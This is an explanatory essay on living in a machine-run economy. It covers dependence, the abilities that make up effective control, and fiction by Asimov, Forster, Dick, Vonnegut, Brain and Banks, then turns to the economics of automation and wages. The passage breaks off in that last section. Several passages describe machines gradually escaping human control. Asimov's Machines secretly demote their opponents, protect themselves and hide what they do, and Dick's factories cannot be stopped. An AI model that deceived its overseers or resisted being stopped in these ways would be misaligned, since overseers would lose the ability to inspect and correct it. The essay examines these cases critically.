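# Living on a machine-run economy: freedom from scarcity and dependence on infrastructure one does not control

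## What a machine-run economy is, and what it means to depend on one

In a machine-run economy, automated systems carry out most production, allocation and maintenance, including the decisions these require. No country has one. Economists, philosophers and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) write about it because machines already do some of this work, and because they disagree about what living on such an economy would be like. Some expect it to end scarcity and work that people do only because they must. Others expect that people will be well fed but no longer able to correct, replace or stop the systems that feed them.

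A definition of a machine-run economy can start with production. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a transition from economies that depend on human labour to economies in which autonomous machines do most of the producing. Its model has three inputs: physical capital, human labour, and "artificial labour", meaning technology that takes over tasks from workers and that its owners can accumulate like other capital. A moving boundary, the automation frontier, sets the share of tasks that artificial labour performs. A definition meant for questions of dependence also has to cover who chooses what the machines make, who receives it, and who repairs the machines.

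Producing means growing, making and moving things. Allocating means deciding who gets what, when and at what price, whether through a market or a plan. Maintaining means inspecting, repairing and replacing equipment, and now includes updating software. Ordinary mechanisation hands only the producing to machines. A power loom weaves, but the mill owner chooses the cloth, a merchant finds the buyers, and a mechanic repairs the loom when it jams. A factory full of robots is still only mechanised if people schedule its work and repair the robots.

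The reverse is also possible, with machines allocating resources while people do the physical work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario called the Production Web, in which automated scheduling, purchasing and management spread from firm to firm. An automated steelmaker buys iron ore from suppliers whose systems immediately return a price and a delivery window, so automated firms come to deal mostly with each other. People still carry boxes, following instructions that a management system sends to their phones. By the definition above, that economy is more machine-run than the amount of human labor in it suggests.

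A machine-run economy can also depend on people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* models an economy that can automate more and more tasks while workers' savings still pay for some of the new machines. "Breakaway" is the point at which automation no longer depends on those savings. Until then, people have some leverage as savers, even where there is little use for their work. Leverage here means the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, votes, custom or cooperation.

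### Dependence, with a town's water as the example

A hypothetical town of 20,000 people owns its waterworks, but software runs them. The software sets the pump schedule, doses the chlorine, and lowers the pressure in some districts when the reservoir runs low. It also detects leaks, orders parts and sends out a contractor. Nobody in the town has thought about the water for ten years. An outside firm wrote the software and maintains it over a network connection.

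People depend on a system when they need it for something essential and cannot get a workable substitute in the time they can do without it. In the town, drinking water is essential but water for lawns is not, though both come through the same pipe. Possible substitutes include tankers, bottled water, an old well, or staff who can work the pumps by hand. A substitute must also arrive in time. If the water tower and people's kitchens hold two days' supply, tankers that come tomorrow would be soon enough, but a pipe to the next town that takes a year to lay would arrive too late.

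Let *T* be the time people can manage without the supply, counting what they have stored, and let *S* be the time a substitute needs before it delivers enough. For an essential good, the town depends on the system when *S* is greater than *T*. The town can reduce its dependence by storing more, which raises *T*, or by keeping a fallback, which lowers *S*. A fallback here is another way of delivering the service, possibly at a lower level, that is staffed, equipped and tested. Testing matters because without it nobody knows how long the fallback, such as a well that has stood unused for twenty years, would take to deliver enough.

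A town may depend on its waterworks for some uses and not others. If the supply failed, tankers could bring enough water to drink but not enough to put out a large fire. The town also depends heavily on its pumps and pipes but perhaps only lightly on the firm behind them. If the firm went bankrupt, the software might keep running for months, which could be long enough to find another supplier.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use nearly the same criteria for infrastructure in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI-related failures could spread or prove permanent. They write that the consequences of a disruption depend on the functions it affects, how long it lasts and what alternatives exist. Duration is a useful addition because people go short only when both the length of the outage, *D*, and *S* exceed *T*. A town with no substitute can therefore go through a dozen brief outages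 unharmed and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of reliability. Supplied stability is steady access to a necessity that people receive without taking part in running the system. Resilience is the capacity to keep or regain essential supply after a shock. Ten years of running taps are decent evidence of supplied stability but poor evidence of resilience, because nobody had to find out what *S* was during those years.

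None of this is special to software. By the same test, a town whose engineers run the waterworks by hand depends on it just as much, and city dwellers have always depended on distant farms. *AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests one way AI could widen the problem. It treats AI as infrastructure that supports activity across the economy, rather than as a tool inside particular firms. If the same AI service schedules the pumps, the tankers and the bottling plant, the town has fewer substitutes than it appears to have. A machine-run economy also changes who can fix problems, which is a question of control.

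### Effective control and how a town can lose it

The town owns its waterworks under a contract. Effective control is distinct from ownership and means the practical ability to inspect, operate, redirect, stop and replace a system. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction when they note that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The five abilities usually occur together, but the town could lose any one and keep the other four.

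- Inspecting. The firm treats its dosing rules as a trade secret. Town staff can run the plant, change its targets, shut the software down and hire a competitor. They cannot find out why the chlorine went up in March.
- Operating. The last employee who could work the pumps by hand retires (what disuse does to skill is a large subject of its own). The town still reads every log, sets the targets and can switch suppliers, but it always needs somebody's software to move the water.
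- Redirecting. The software keeps electricity costs down, and the firm offers no setting that would put pressure in the old quarter first. Staff can override it by hand for a weekend. They are too few to do so all year.
- Stopping. Staff can take over any single pump, but the switch for the software as a whole is in the firm's data centre. It goes on commanding every pump that nobody is holding.
- Replacing. The sensors work only with this firm's program. A rival would have to dig up and renew them all, at a price the town cannot pay.

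In practice, the ability to stop the software is not fully separate from the ability to operate the plant. If nobody can run the plant without the software, stopping it means the taps run dry once the water tower is empty. People may then not dare to press a stop button, which leaves them with little control even if the button works. Sienicki and Sienicki include this dependence in their account of intervention. They consider whether people can observe a process, locate it, isolate it and have the authority to act, but also how far important functions depend on the system and whether an independent fallback exists.

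But requiring everyone to hold these abilities would be asking too much, since the average resident never could run a waterworks. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, meaningful agency requires that people can shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement through suitable institutions. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every component. In the town, then, somebody who answers to the residents has to hold the five abilities.

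### Three possible controllers

That somebody could be missing in different ways, depending on who holds the abilities instead.

If a private firm buys the waterworks, residents can complain or sue, but they usually can't switch to another supplier of piped water. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) proposes decentralised and commonly owned infrastructure. Its main concern, taken from Yanis Varoufakis, is "technofeudalism", his name for the concentration of economic power around digital platforms.

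A state might run the water supply for the whole country through a ministry. Residents could then influence the supplier through votes, courts and protest, provided these function. But the state would be their only supplier, and it would also make the law.

The machines themselves might also end up in control, through ordinary business decisions. A firm might let its software write the updates and choose the suppliers, while those suppliers automate their sales and managers approve changes they cannot check. No person could then inspect, operate, redirect, stop or replace the system, although every document would still name an owner. The machines would not need to be hostile or conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same process in whole societies, where each act of delegation can be reasonable but together they can leave people with formal authority and no effective influence. They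 add that delegation alone does not show this has happened, since people may still have workable ways to take decisions back.

Real arrangements mix the three. In the example, a public body owns the plant, a private firm can change the code, and software makes the hourly decisions, so no single party controls the water. To describe who is in control, one has to identify who holds each of the five abilities. Concentrated access can give a few organisations outsized authority, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, but spreading access widely may leave no one able to monitor and govern powerful systems.

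### The two readings

On the favourable reading, a machine-run economy would supply food, water, heat and medicine steadily and cheaply, and nobody would have to take a miserable job in order to eat. Most people have lacked this security for most of history. People have always depended on things they did not run, such as the weather, a landlord or an employer, and they could fare better depending on a well-maintained machine than on any of these. *Anarchist Automation* lists the main books in this tradition. Srnicek and Williams (2015) argue for full automation together with a universal basic income, Bastani (2019) argues for abundance in its most extreme form, and Rifkin (2014) expects scarcity to disappear as the cost of making one more unit falls towards zero.

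On the unfavourable reading, the same steady supply is worrying because it gives people no occasion to learn to manage without it. Their skills fade, their work is no longer needed, and the supply depends on the controller's wishes and on the system continuing to work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible future in which people are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any real say over where civilisation is heading. Some philosophers would object even to a controller who never abused the position, because they consider living under unchecked power a harm in itself, which they call domination.

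People who hold these readings often agree on the facts. Both sides might accept, for example, that the town's water has not failed in ten years, that the bill has halved, and that no employee can run the plant by hand. One side emphasizes the reliable service and lower bill, and thinks the people who would have operated the plant now have better things to do. The other side is more concerned about the lack of operators, because the water could still fail and a lower bill would not help if it did.

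*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence, describes both outcomes. It argues that markets left alone drift towards a "Hollow Economy" of "explosive nominal output but decaying human agency", in which automated systems hit measurable targets while the gap between those targets and what people wanted keeps growing. If societies fund ways to check what machines do and train people to do the checking, it expects the broadest expansion of public goods in generations. Output is high in both futures, but they differ in whether anyone can still verify it. Part of the disagreement is factual, since researchers can study how often such systems fail, how quickly people lose skills and how those who control the systems behave.

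### How far off it is

Measured adoption of AI is growing fast but is still shallow. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period ending on 4 October 2026, according to the Census table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was 25.0% on 1 November, but by then an executive order had made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, so the last figures may not be comparable, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, he puts the share at 40.7%, averaged over the six surveys up to early October.

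Surveys of people show higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Neither figure measures whether people or firms have handed decisions over to AI.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, shows how deeply firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to augment tasks. Only 2% of firms reported AI-related job decreases, though these were more common among firms that used AI in more functions.

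*EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that 42% of the small and medium-sized European companies in a Eurobarometer survey used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps to assign, schedule or monitor staff). Most of them said that people make the decisions, and only 2% were fully automated. That 2% is the most relevant of these figures to allocation.

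AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are closer than chatbots to what a machine-run economy would need. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed alumni of its US small-business programme, a keen group that does not represent small firms in general. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into core operations. Only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

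Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China. China has by far the largest stock, but it had only 166 robots for every 10,000 people employed, or about one for every 60, according to IFR data reposted by Hernández Dalas (2026) in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. These counts do not show who repairs the robots.

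Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have a mixed record. In the third quarter of 2023, US businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. TechInformed takes both comparisons from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That would be steady growth in one kind of machine, mostly in factories where people will presumably still do the scheduling and repairs.

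## Fictional machine economies as thought experiments

Nobody can yet observe how people fare in a machine-run economy, but fiction writers have imagined several. Readers can use these stories as thought experiments by changing a condition and seeing whether their judgement changes. The conditions that matter most here are who controls the system, whether it works, whether people can leave, and whether they know the truth about it.

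A story can show that a reader's judgement of a machine economy depends on a particular condition. If a reader likes the economy until the machines turn out to lie, honesty mattered to that reader. But the story is not evidence of how likely machines are to lie, because the author decided that they would. Plots also tend to change several conditions at once, so it takes some care to work out which one caused the reader's reaction.

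### Asimov's Machines

"The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052, four computers called the Machines direct the economy of a united Earth, one for each region. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, says that unemployment and shortages have ended, and that it hardly matters any more who owns a factory, since any owner would use it as the Machines direct. People follow the Machines voluntarily because they know it is the wisest course.

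Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a Spanish mercury mine produces too little, and a food plant in Tientsin lays people off. Byerley asks the robot company's head of research to check the Machines. He replies that no human could, because people designed a computer that helped to design a more complex one, and so on through ten steps. When they ask a Machine to explain the steel figures, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

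The officials who run the four regions are not worried. The Eastern official calls his own job largely a sinecure. He admits that waste has risen from about 0.001% of turnover to just under 0.1%, but he blames the growing complexity of the food industry. The Tropical official thinks his region could manage without its Machine, though more slowly. That would be a fallback in the previous section's sense, but nobody has tested it.

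Byerley notices that the people involved in the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring instructions on purpose and wants to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible posts. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, argues in five steps that he has cause and effect reversed.

1. Disobedience cannot explain the errors. When an executive disobeys, the Machine treats this as data and adjusts its next instruction, so that the executive's disobedience leads to the right result anyway.
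2. The Machines serve all of humanity, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity as a whole.
3. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines would disrupt the economy most. The Machines must therefore protect themselves.
4. They do this by moving their opponents out of influential positions, with as little harm as possible. A plant manager named Vrasayana loses his factory to a competitor and becomes an engineer there on lower pay.
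5. They hide what they are doing because the knowledge would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy.

Byerley says that if Calvin is right, then so is the Society, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." People were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic forces they did not understand. The Machines do understand these forces, and nobody can stop the Machines. Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, because people can now avoid every conflict.

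By this point they are no longer arguing about what happened. Both readings rest on the same demotions and the same secrecy. Byerley compares the Machines' rule with people deciding for themselves, while Calvin compares it with famine and war. (Whether rule by a planner is really like being at the mercy of the weather is a question for political philosophy.)

The argument also has a factual weakness, which Calvin half admits. She calls her account a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience. Four small errors and a refusal to explain would look the same if the Machines were breaking down or had begun to pursue some other aim. Nobody in the story can tell these possibilities apart, because nobody can inspect a Machine. When Byerley asks how they can take the chance that she is right, she says only that they must. Her hopeful reading therefore depends on the First Law holding, which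 the characters have to take on trust. She is not a neutral judge either, since she says elsewhere in the book that she likes robots considerably better than human beings, and she suspects that Byerley is a robot.

The secrecy also does more damage than Calvin allows. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, insists that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it later changed its answer. His superiors assume that he is covering up his own mistake and offer him a lower post, so he quits. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth. Had the Machines announced that they were demoting him for his politics, the steel output and the canal would have been the same, but he could have defended himself, and other people could have decided whether they wanted an economy run like that.

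### Forster and the loss of repair

Asimov's Machines always work, if Calvin is right. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines such a system breaking down. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where the Machine provides food, music, hot baths and medicine at the press of a button. They talk to each other through screens, and most have come to worship the Machine. One of them, Vashti, gives lectures from her armchair, while her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the Earth.

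In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people lose control through increasing specialisation, not because anyone seizes power. A Central Committee announces decisions, but Forster denies that it causes them. Each year, workers know their own duties better and their neighbours' less, until nobody understands the whole. The designers left complete instructions when they died, but their successors each mastered only a part. The written knowledge survives, and nobody can put it together.

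The breakdown is slow at first. Vashti hears gasping sounds in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair that does not come. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that she can complain to it only through the committee she is complaining about. The fruit goes mouldy and the bath water starts to stink, and after a while people stop minding. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the repair committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, but the power station is in France. Communications fail next, followed by light and air.

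In the previous section's notation, *T* (how long people can manage without the supply) is very short for air, and *S* (how long a substitute takes) has no limit because nobody is preparing one. Forster includes one part that does not depend on the power station, the door of Vashti's room, which swings on its own hinge. The door still opens, but it leads to a tunnel full of people struggling to breathe.

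These people die because they can neither repair the Machine nor leave the city. Years earlier, anyone with a permit could put on a respirator and visit the surface. The authorities then abolished respirators, and hardly anyone objected, because people who considered themselves sensible had no wish to go. With respirators, some people might have escaped when the city failed. A crew who understood the whole Machine might have made escape unnecessary. The city also lacks accurate information about the outside. Officially, the surface no longer supports life, but Kuno, who climbed up an old ventilation shaft, says he met people living there.

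In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel reads the story as a tale of technological alienation that comments on screen culture. Alienation is certainly a theme, since Kuno begs his mother to visit him in person, but it is separate from dependence. The people would have been just as isolated if the Machine had kept working, and meeting face to face every day would not have saved them when the air failed.

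Forster's "The Machine Stops" is a poor guide to how people lose abilities. The authorities in the story kill infants who seem likely to grow up strong, so the characters are weak partly because of a policy, and disuse alone might weaken people much less.

### Supply without a stop button, and supply without a job

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), the machines will not stop, which is the opposite of the problem in Forster's city. During a global war, a network of fortified automatic factories took over making and delivering food and consumer goods. Five years later, the survivors want control back before the factories use up the planet's resources. They destroy a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They pretend to be disgusted by the milk, and the truck gives them a complaints checklist, where they write in the blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled".

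The network responds to this nonsense by sending a machine that can hold a conversation but cannot handle concepts, so the survivors cannot persuade it to shut the factories down. They then trick neighbouring factories into fighting over rare materials. The factories wreck each other, and the survivors seem to have won until they search the ruins. Below one destroyed plant they find a level still working and firing out metal seeds, each able to build a miniature factory.

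The survivors have plenty of goods and can send feedback about them, but they cannot redirect or stop the system. Dick gives them a practical reason to want that control, since the factories will eventually run out of raw materials. Imagining a factory network that recycles everything tests how much this reason matters. Readers who would be content with such a network were worried about resources, while those who would still want an off switch think that being able to refuse matters even when the deliveries do no harm.

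In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), by contrast, a few people are in charge. While most Americans were away fighting a world war, managers and engineers learned to run factories with hardly any workers. Ten years after the war, they live on one side of the river in Ilium, New York, and the people whom machines have replaced live on the other, in mass-produced houses. These people are housed, but nobody needs them for anything. One of them, a machinist named Rudy Hertz, was so good at his job that engineers recorded his movements for the machines to copy.

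Vonnegut had worked for General Electric, where in 1949 he saw a computer-operated milling machine cut parts that were very expensive for a machinist to make. He said in a 1973 interview that there was nothing vicious about letting a little box make the decisions, but that it was too bad for the people who got their dignity from their jobs.

Asimov avoids this problem by assuming that displaced workers will still be needed elsewhere. In his story, the Tientsin workers can move to other jobs or to a new plant in Ceylon, and one official says capable people are still scarce. If machines replaced those people too, Calvin's case would be harder to make, because the economy would be just as stable but full of people like Rudy Hertz.

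Vonnegut's displaced workers have also lost their leverage, since people without jobs can't stop a factory by striking. They can still riot, and eventually they do, smashing the automated factories and then everything else that produces anything. The army surrounds the town, and while the rebels wait to surrender, people start repairing the machines without being told to. The ending is open to more than one reading, but it suggests that they missed the work more than they hated the machines. It also shows that they can still fix things, which nobody in Forster's city could do. Vonnegut's townspeople are miserable even though they could probably survive a breakdown that would kill Vashti.

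### The same machines under different owners

Brain's 2003 novel *Manna* describes two societies with similar technology. In one, the United States, a program called Manna first gives instructions to fast-food workers through headsets, then spreads across the service industry. Machines then replace most of the workers, and a wealthy few own what is left. The narrator ends up in a vast government housing project that keeps him fed and safe, but the water contains contraceptives and he has little hope of getting out.

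Then two women arrive and take him to the Australia Project. Robots make everything there too, but every resident has an equal share of the output. People pay only for the resources their choices use up. Some do research and some lounge around all day. About half live almost entirely in virtual reality. The narrator moves to a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he builds his own house and grows his own food.

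This looks like a clean test of ownership, but other things differ too. Australia has far more to go round, and it has shared principles that everyone learns on arrival. One can separate ownership from these by imagining that the American owners became generous. They take the contraceptives out of the water, build pleasant houses, and let people travel wherever they like. They still own everything and can change their minds. Most of what makes the American half frightening would be gone, and what remains of the objection would be an objection to private ownership itself. The novel does not settle whether anything would remain. It does show how much can hang on a share certificate, because the narrator gets into Australia only through stock that his father had bought years before. (Who owns such systems in the real world is a separate matter, and an empirical one.)

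Owning the machines does not give the Australians effective control of them either. Each new resident gets a brain implant, and the narrator asks his friend Linda what would stop somebody from hijacking the system and turning everyone into zombies. Linda says she is no engineer, but the best explanation she has heard is that the system thinks about what it learns, as a conscious person would, instead of blindly running programs, and that its moral code is stricter than most people's. This should not have reassured him very much, because people who think about what they learn still fall for lies. More importantly, neither of them can check whether the explanation is true, so although they own the machines, they rely on trust, much as Calvin does.

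Their dependence may also soon grow. Researchers in Australia expect that within about five years they will be able to keep a person's brain alive on a rack, without the body, for those who want to live only in virtual reality. Such a person would rely on the system constantly to stay alive. The villagers at least know how to grow food, although they learned it for pleasure and nobody treats the village as a fallback.

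### Banks's Culture, the strongest favourable case

The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its most powerful members are the Minds, artificial intelligences that run its starships and most of its artificial worlds. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society in which machines do all the necessary work, human labour has become something like a hobby, and nobody goes hungry or fears disease.

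Banks answers most of the problems in the other stories. Forster's city dies because everything depends on one power station and nobody understands the whole. In the Culture, each of the largest ships holds all the civilisation's knowledge and can do anything that the rest can do, so a disaster in one place would leave many complete substitutes. The Culture deals with Dick's problem through referendums, which almost anyone can call on any subject and in which each citizen, human or machine, has one vote.

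Banks also takes Vonnegut's problem seriously. He writes that people hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless. His solution is to adjust how much supervision the machines need so that anyone who wants to take part in the work can. Many others take satisfaction in the good deeds of Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, without taking part in them. The adjustable supervision may be the least convincing part of the design, since a person who supervises a machine only because someone left a gap for them to fill might feel like a child who is allowed to help with the cooking.

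People can also leave the Culture. Before a major war, the ships and habitats voted on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. Many of the neutral ships and habitats stayed separate after the war. Individuals can leave too, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival in whatever society they choose. Leaving is therefore much easier for a group that already has its own ship or habitat, and so normally its own Mind.

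The Culture's information network is open to everyone. Banks told Strange Horizons that the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing, even when it interfered in other societies without permission. Asimov's Machines would fail that test, since they refuse to explain themselves even to the World Co-ordinator.

Humans control little in Iain M. Banks's Culture. After a referendum, a supervising machine usually carries out the decision, while people take turns as liaison officers. Ships do not need their human passengers, whose status Banks puts "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though he says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour. So votes count because the Minds choose to respect them. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, calls the Minds the governors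 of the worlds that people live in and suggests that this liberal utopia may contain the seeds of its own critique.

Banks prefers planned economies to markets, but he thinks the real ones lacked the constant and decisive participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals and in designing and carrying out the plans. The Culture's citizens can vote on goals, but it is much less clear that they design or carry out anything important.

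He also acknowledges his assumptions. The Minds are friendly because their designers, nearly always other machines, made them to enjoy existence and to want to understand things. He thinks it quite possible that real artificial intelligences would help their makers, but accepts that they might want nothing to do with them. He also admits that the Culture's early history could easily have gone another way, when the first space habitats were breaking free from the states and companies that had built them. He replies that repression has to win every time, while the rebels need to win only once. This argument holds only if the rebels keep getting new chances, and a government or company with firm enough control of the machines might be able to end those chances with a single victory.

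### The conditions side by side

| Story | Who controls the system | Does supply work? | Can people leave or refuse? | Do they know the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Four Machines | Yes, with tiny errors | No; the Machines correct for disobedience | No; Calvin can only guess |
| "The Machine Stops" | Nobody, though committees remain | Until repair fails | Not once respirators are gone | No; they think the surface is dead |
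| "Autofac" | The factories | Yes, while resources last | No; refused goods come back | Partly; the seeds surprise them |
| *Player Piano* | Managers and engineers | Yes | Hardly, for displaced workers | Yes, broadly |
| *Manna*, United States | A wealthy few | Yes, at a basic level | No | Not central to the story |
| *Manna*, Australia | Residents own it; robots run it | Yes, generously | They choose freely how to live | They rely on assurances |
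| The Culture | Minds, guided by referendums | Yes, generously | Yes, but individuals lose the technology | Largely; information is open |

Every society in the table has a working supply system, at least for a time, so steady supply does not explain why some are pleasant and others frightening. Asimov's world and the Culture are the most useful pair to compare. In both, well-meaning machines far beyond human understanding run a prosperous economy. Someone who would accept the Culture but not Asimov's Machines probably cares about openness or being able to leave. Someone who would reject both is likely to object that people could not overrule the machines in either, and better service would not answer that objection.

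The table has no column for a tested fallback because the stories describe almost none. The Tropical official thinks his region could cope without its Machine, and the Australian villagers grow vegetables because they enjoy it. Only the Culture has shown that part of it can carry on without the rest, when the neutral ships and habitats broke away, but they took their machines with them.

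## The argument that automation could free people from scarcity

Banks could simply write that machines do all the necessary work and nobody goes hungry. People who expect something similar of a real economy have to argue for it, and their argument needs four premises:

1. Machines can produce enough for everyone.
2. The output reaches everyone.
3. People can live well without having to work.
4. What people gain outweighs what they lose.

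If all four hold, a machine-run economy would free people from scarcity and be worth having. But any one could fail even if the others held. A country could automate its farms and still let people go hungry, or it could feed everybody and find that most people were miserable.

### Whether machines can produce enough

In 1930, early in the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay about life a hundred years later. He reasoned that capital growing by 2% a year becomes about seven and a half times as large in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He therefore predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. Barring major wars or a large rise in population, he expected people to have solved the problem of subsistence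 by then, or come close.

The essay is famous for its fifteen-hour week, which Keynes based on how much work he thought people would want, not on how much production would require. He thought most people would be discontented with no work at all and that three hours a day would satisfy them, so they should share out whatever work was left.

Output grew roughly as Keynes expected, despite a world war and a much larger population. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds US output per person on track to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Working hours did not keep falling as Keynes expected. The average American week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so he was extending a century-old trend, and it continued for another four decades, to just under 39 hours in 1970. The decline then stopped, and the average week was 38.5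 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

Friedman's main explanation is that most families never received the eightfold gain. Real median family income grew 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3% a year from then until 2012. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers rose from $12.27 to $21.23 in the first period but was down to $20.13 by 2013. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* gives a similar explanation, though it dates the break to the 1980s.

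Unequal gains cannot fully explain why working hours stopped falling in the 1970s. At its average growth rate from 1947 to 2012, median income would multiply by about three and a half in a century. A family content with its great-grandparents' standard of living could work less than a third of the hours they did, but hardly any families have chosen to. Friedman also mentions habit, the influence of other people's spending, and work becoming less unpleasant. Almost half of American workers were on farms in 1870, and about 1% are now. But these changes were under way long before the 1970s, so they do not explain why hours stopped falling then.

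Keynes saw part of the difficulty in 1930, when he separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and turn to other things. He gave less weight to goods that become necessities once most people have them, such as the mobile phone that many job applicants now need.

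Institutions also affect how much people work. According to OECD figures, the average German worker works roughly a quarter fewer hours a year than the average American, partly because more Germans work part-time. The historical record therefore supports the claim that output can multiply, but gives little reason to expect people to automatically take the gain as free time.

Producing enough does not guarantee that everyone eats, either. *Anarchist Automation* cites estimates that extreme poverty has fallen from about 36% of the world's population to under 10% over three decades, while about 735 million people still face chronic hunger. It concludes that the main obstacle to wider access is now plausibly institutional rather than purely technical.

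### What stays scarce

Post-scarcity is a condition in which machines make most goods so cheaply that nobody needs to ration them. Information already comes close, since another copy of a program or an encyclopedia costs almost nothing. *Anarchist Automation* proposes making such goods free to everyone. Food, energy and manufactured goods still cost something to produce, so it proposes that the community pay for a guaranteed minimum of these. It openly calls this guarantee redistribution, whereas some other writers on abundance would rely on prices falling towards zero.

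Land fits the pattern of falling costs less well. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most homeowners are paying for the building and the chance to live near other people. Machines could put up more buildings, and fewer people would need to live near an office. But the world would still have only one most beautiful beach, and Trammell expects the very rich to bid up its price.

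People can expand the energy supply, but machines would compete with them for it. Minerals could also run short. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy moving toward full automation and finds that a fixed supply of minerals or other matter can hold back growth and eventually lead to stagnation with very low wages.

Status would stay scarce, because making everybody richer cannot put everybody in the top tenth. Human attention is limited by the length of the day, but it is less clear how much of it people would insist on. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly, and doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that people value sport, for example, because humans struggle and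 achieve something in it. Both could be right, since patients mostly want to get better, while spectators want to watch a person.

These limits don't seriously threaten the premise that automation could produce enough food, heat, shelter and medicine, but they do cast doubt on the larger claim that prices and rivalry would disappear.

### What full automation would do to wages

Most people now get their share of output as pay, so the question of distribution starts with wages. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Average pay equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so pay can rise while the share falls. For example, workers who get 60% of an output of 100 receive 60. If automation raises output to 130 and cuts their share to 50%, they receive 65.

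*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that automation in rich countries can raise average wages even as labour's share of income falls. The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied. Their result assumes competitive markets. They expect wages to fall if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power.

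*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same combination of rising wages and a falling labour share when AI complements workers. When AI can replace workers perfectly, wages in the model fall, but output per worker still rises.

Korinek and Suh examine what happens as the economy approaches that point. In their model, production needs many tasks, which are poor substitutes for one another. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity limit that rises over time. The table applies their equations to an invented economy with three machines for each worker. A machine does as much as a person at any task it can do, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and the output of one worker without machines counts as 1.

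| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Three quarters | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 4 | 1 | 25% |

At first machines take over some tasks and workers become the scarce input in the rest, so their pay more than doubles. But wages collapse before automation is complete. By the time machines can do three quarters of the tasks, so many workers are available for the remaining quarter that one more worker is worth no more than one more machine.

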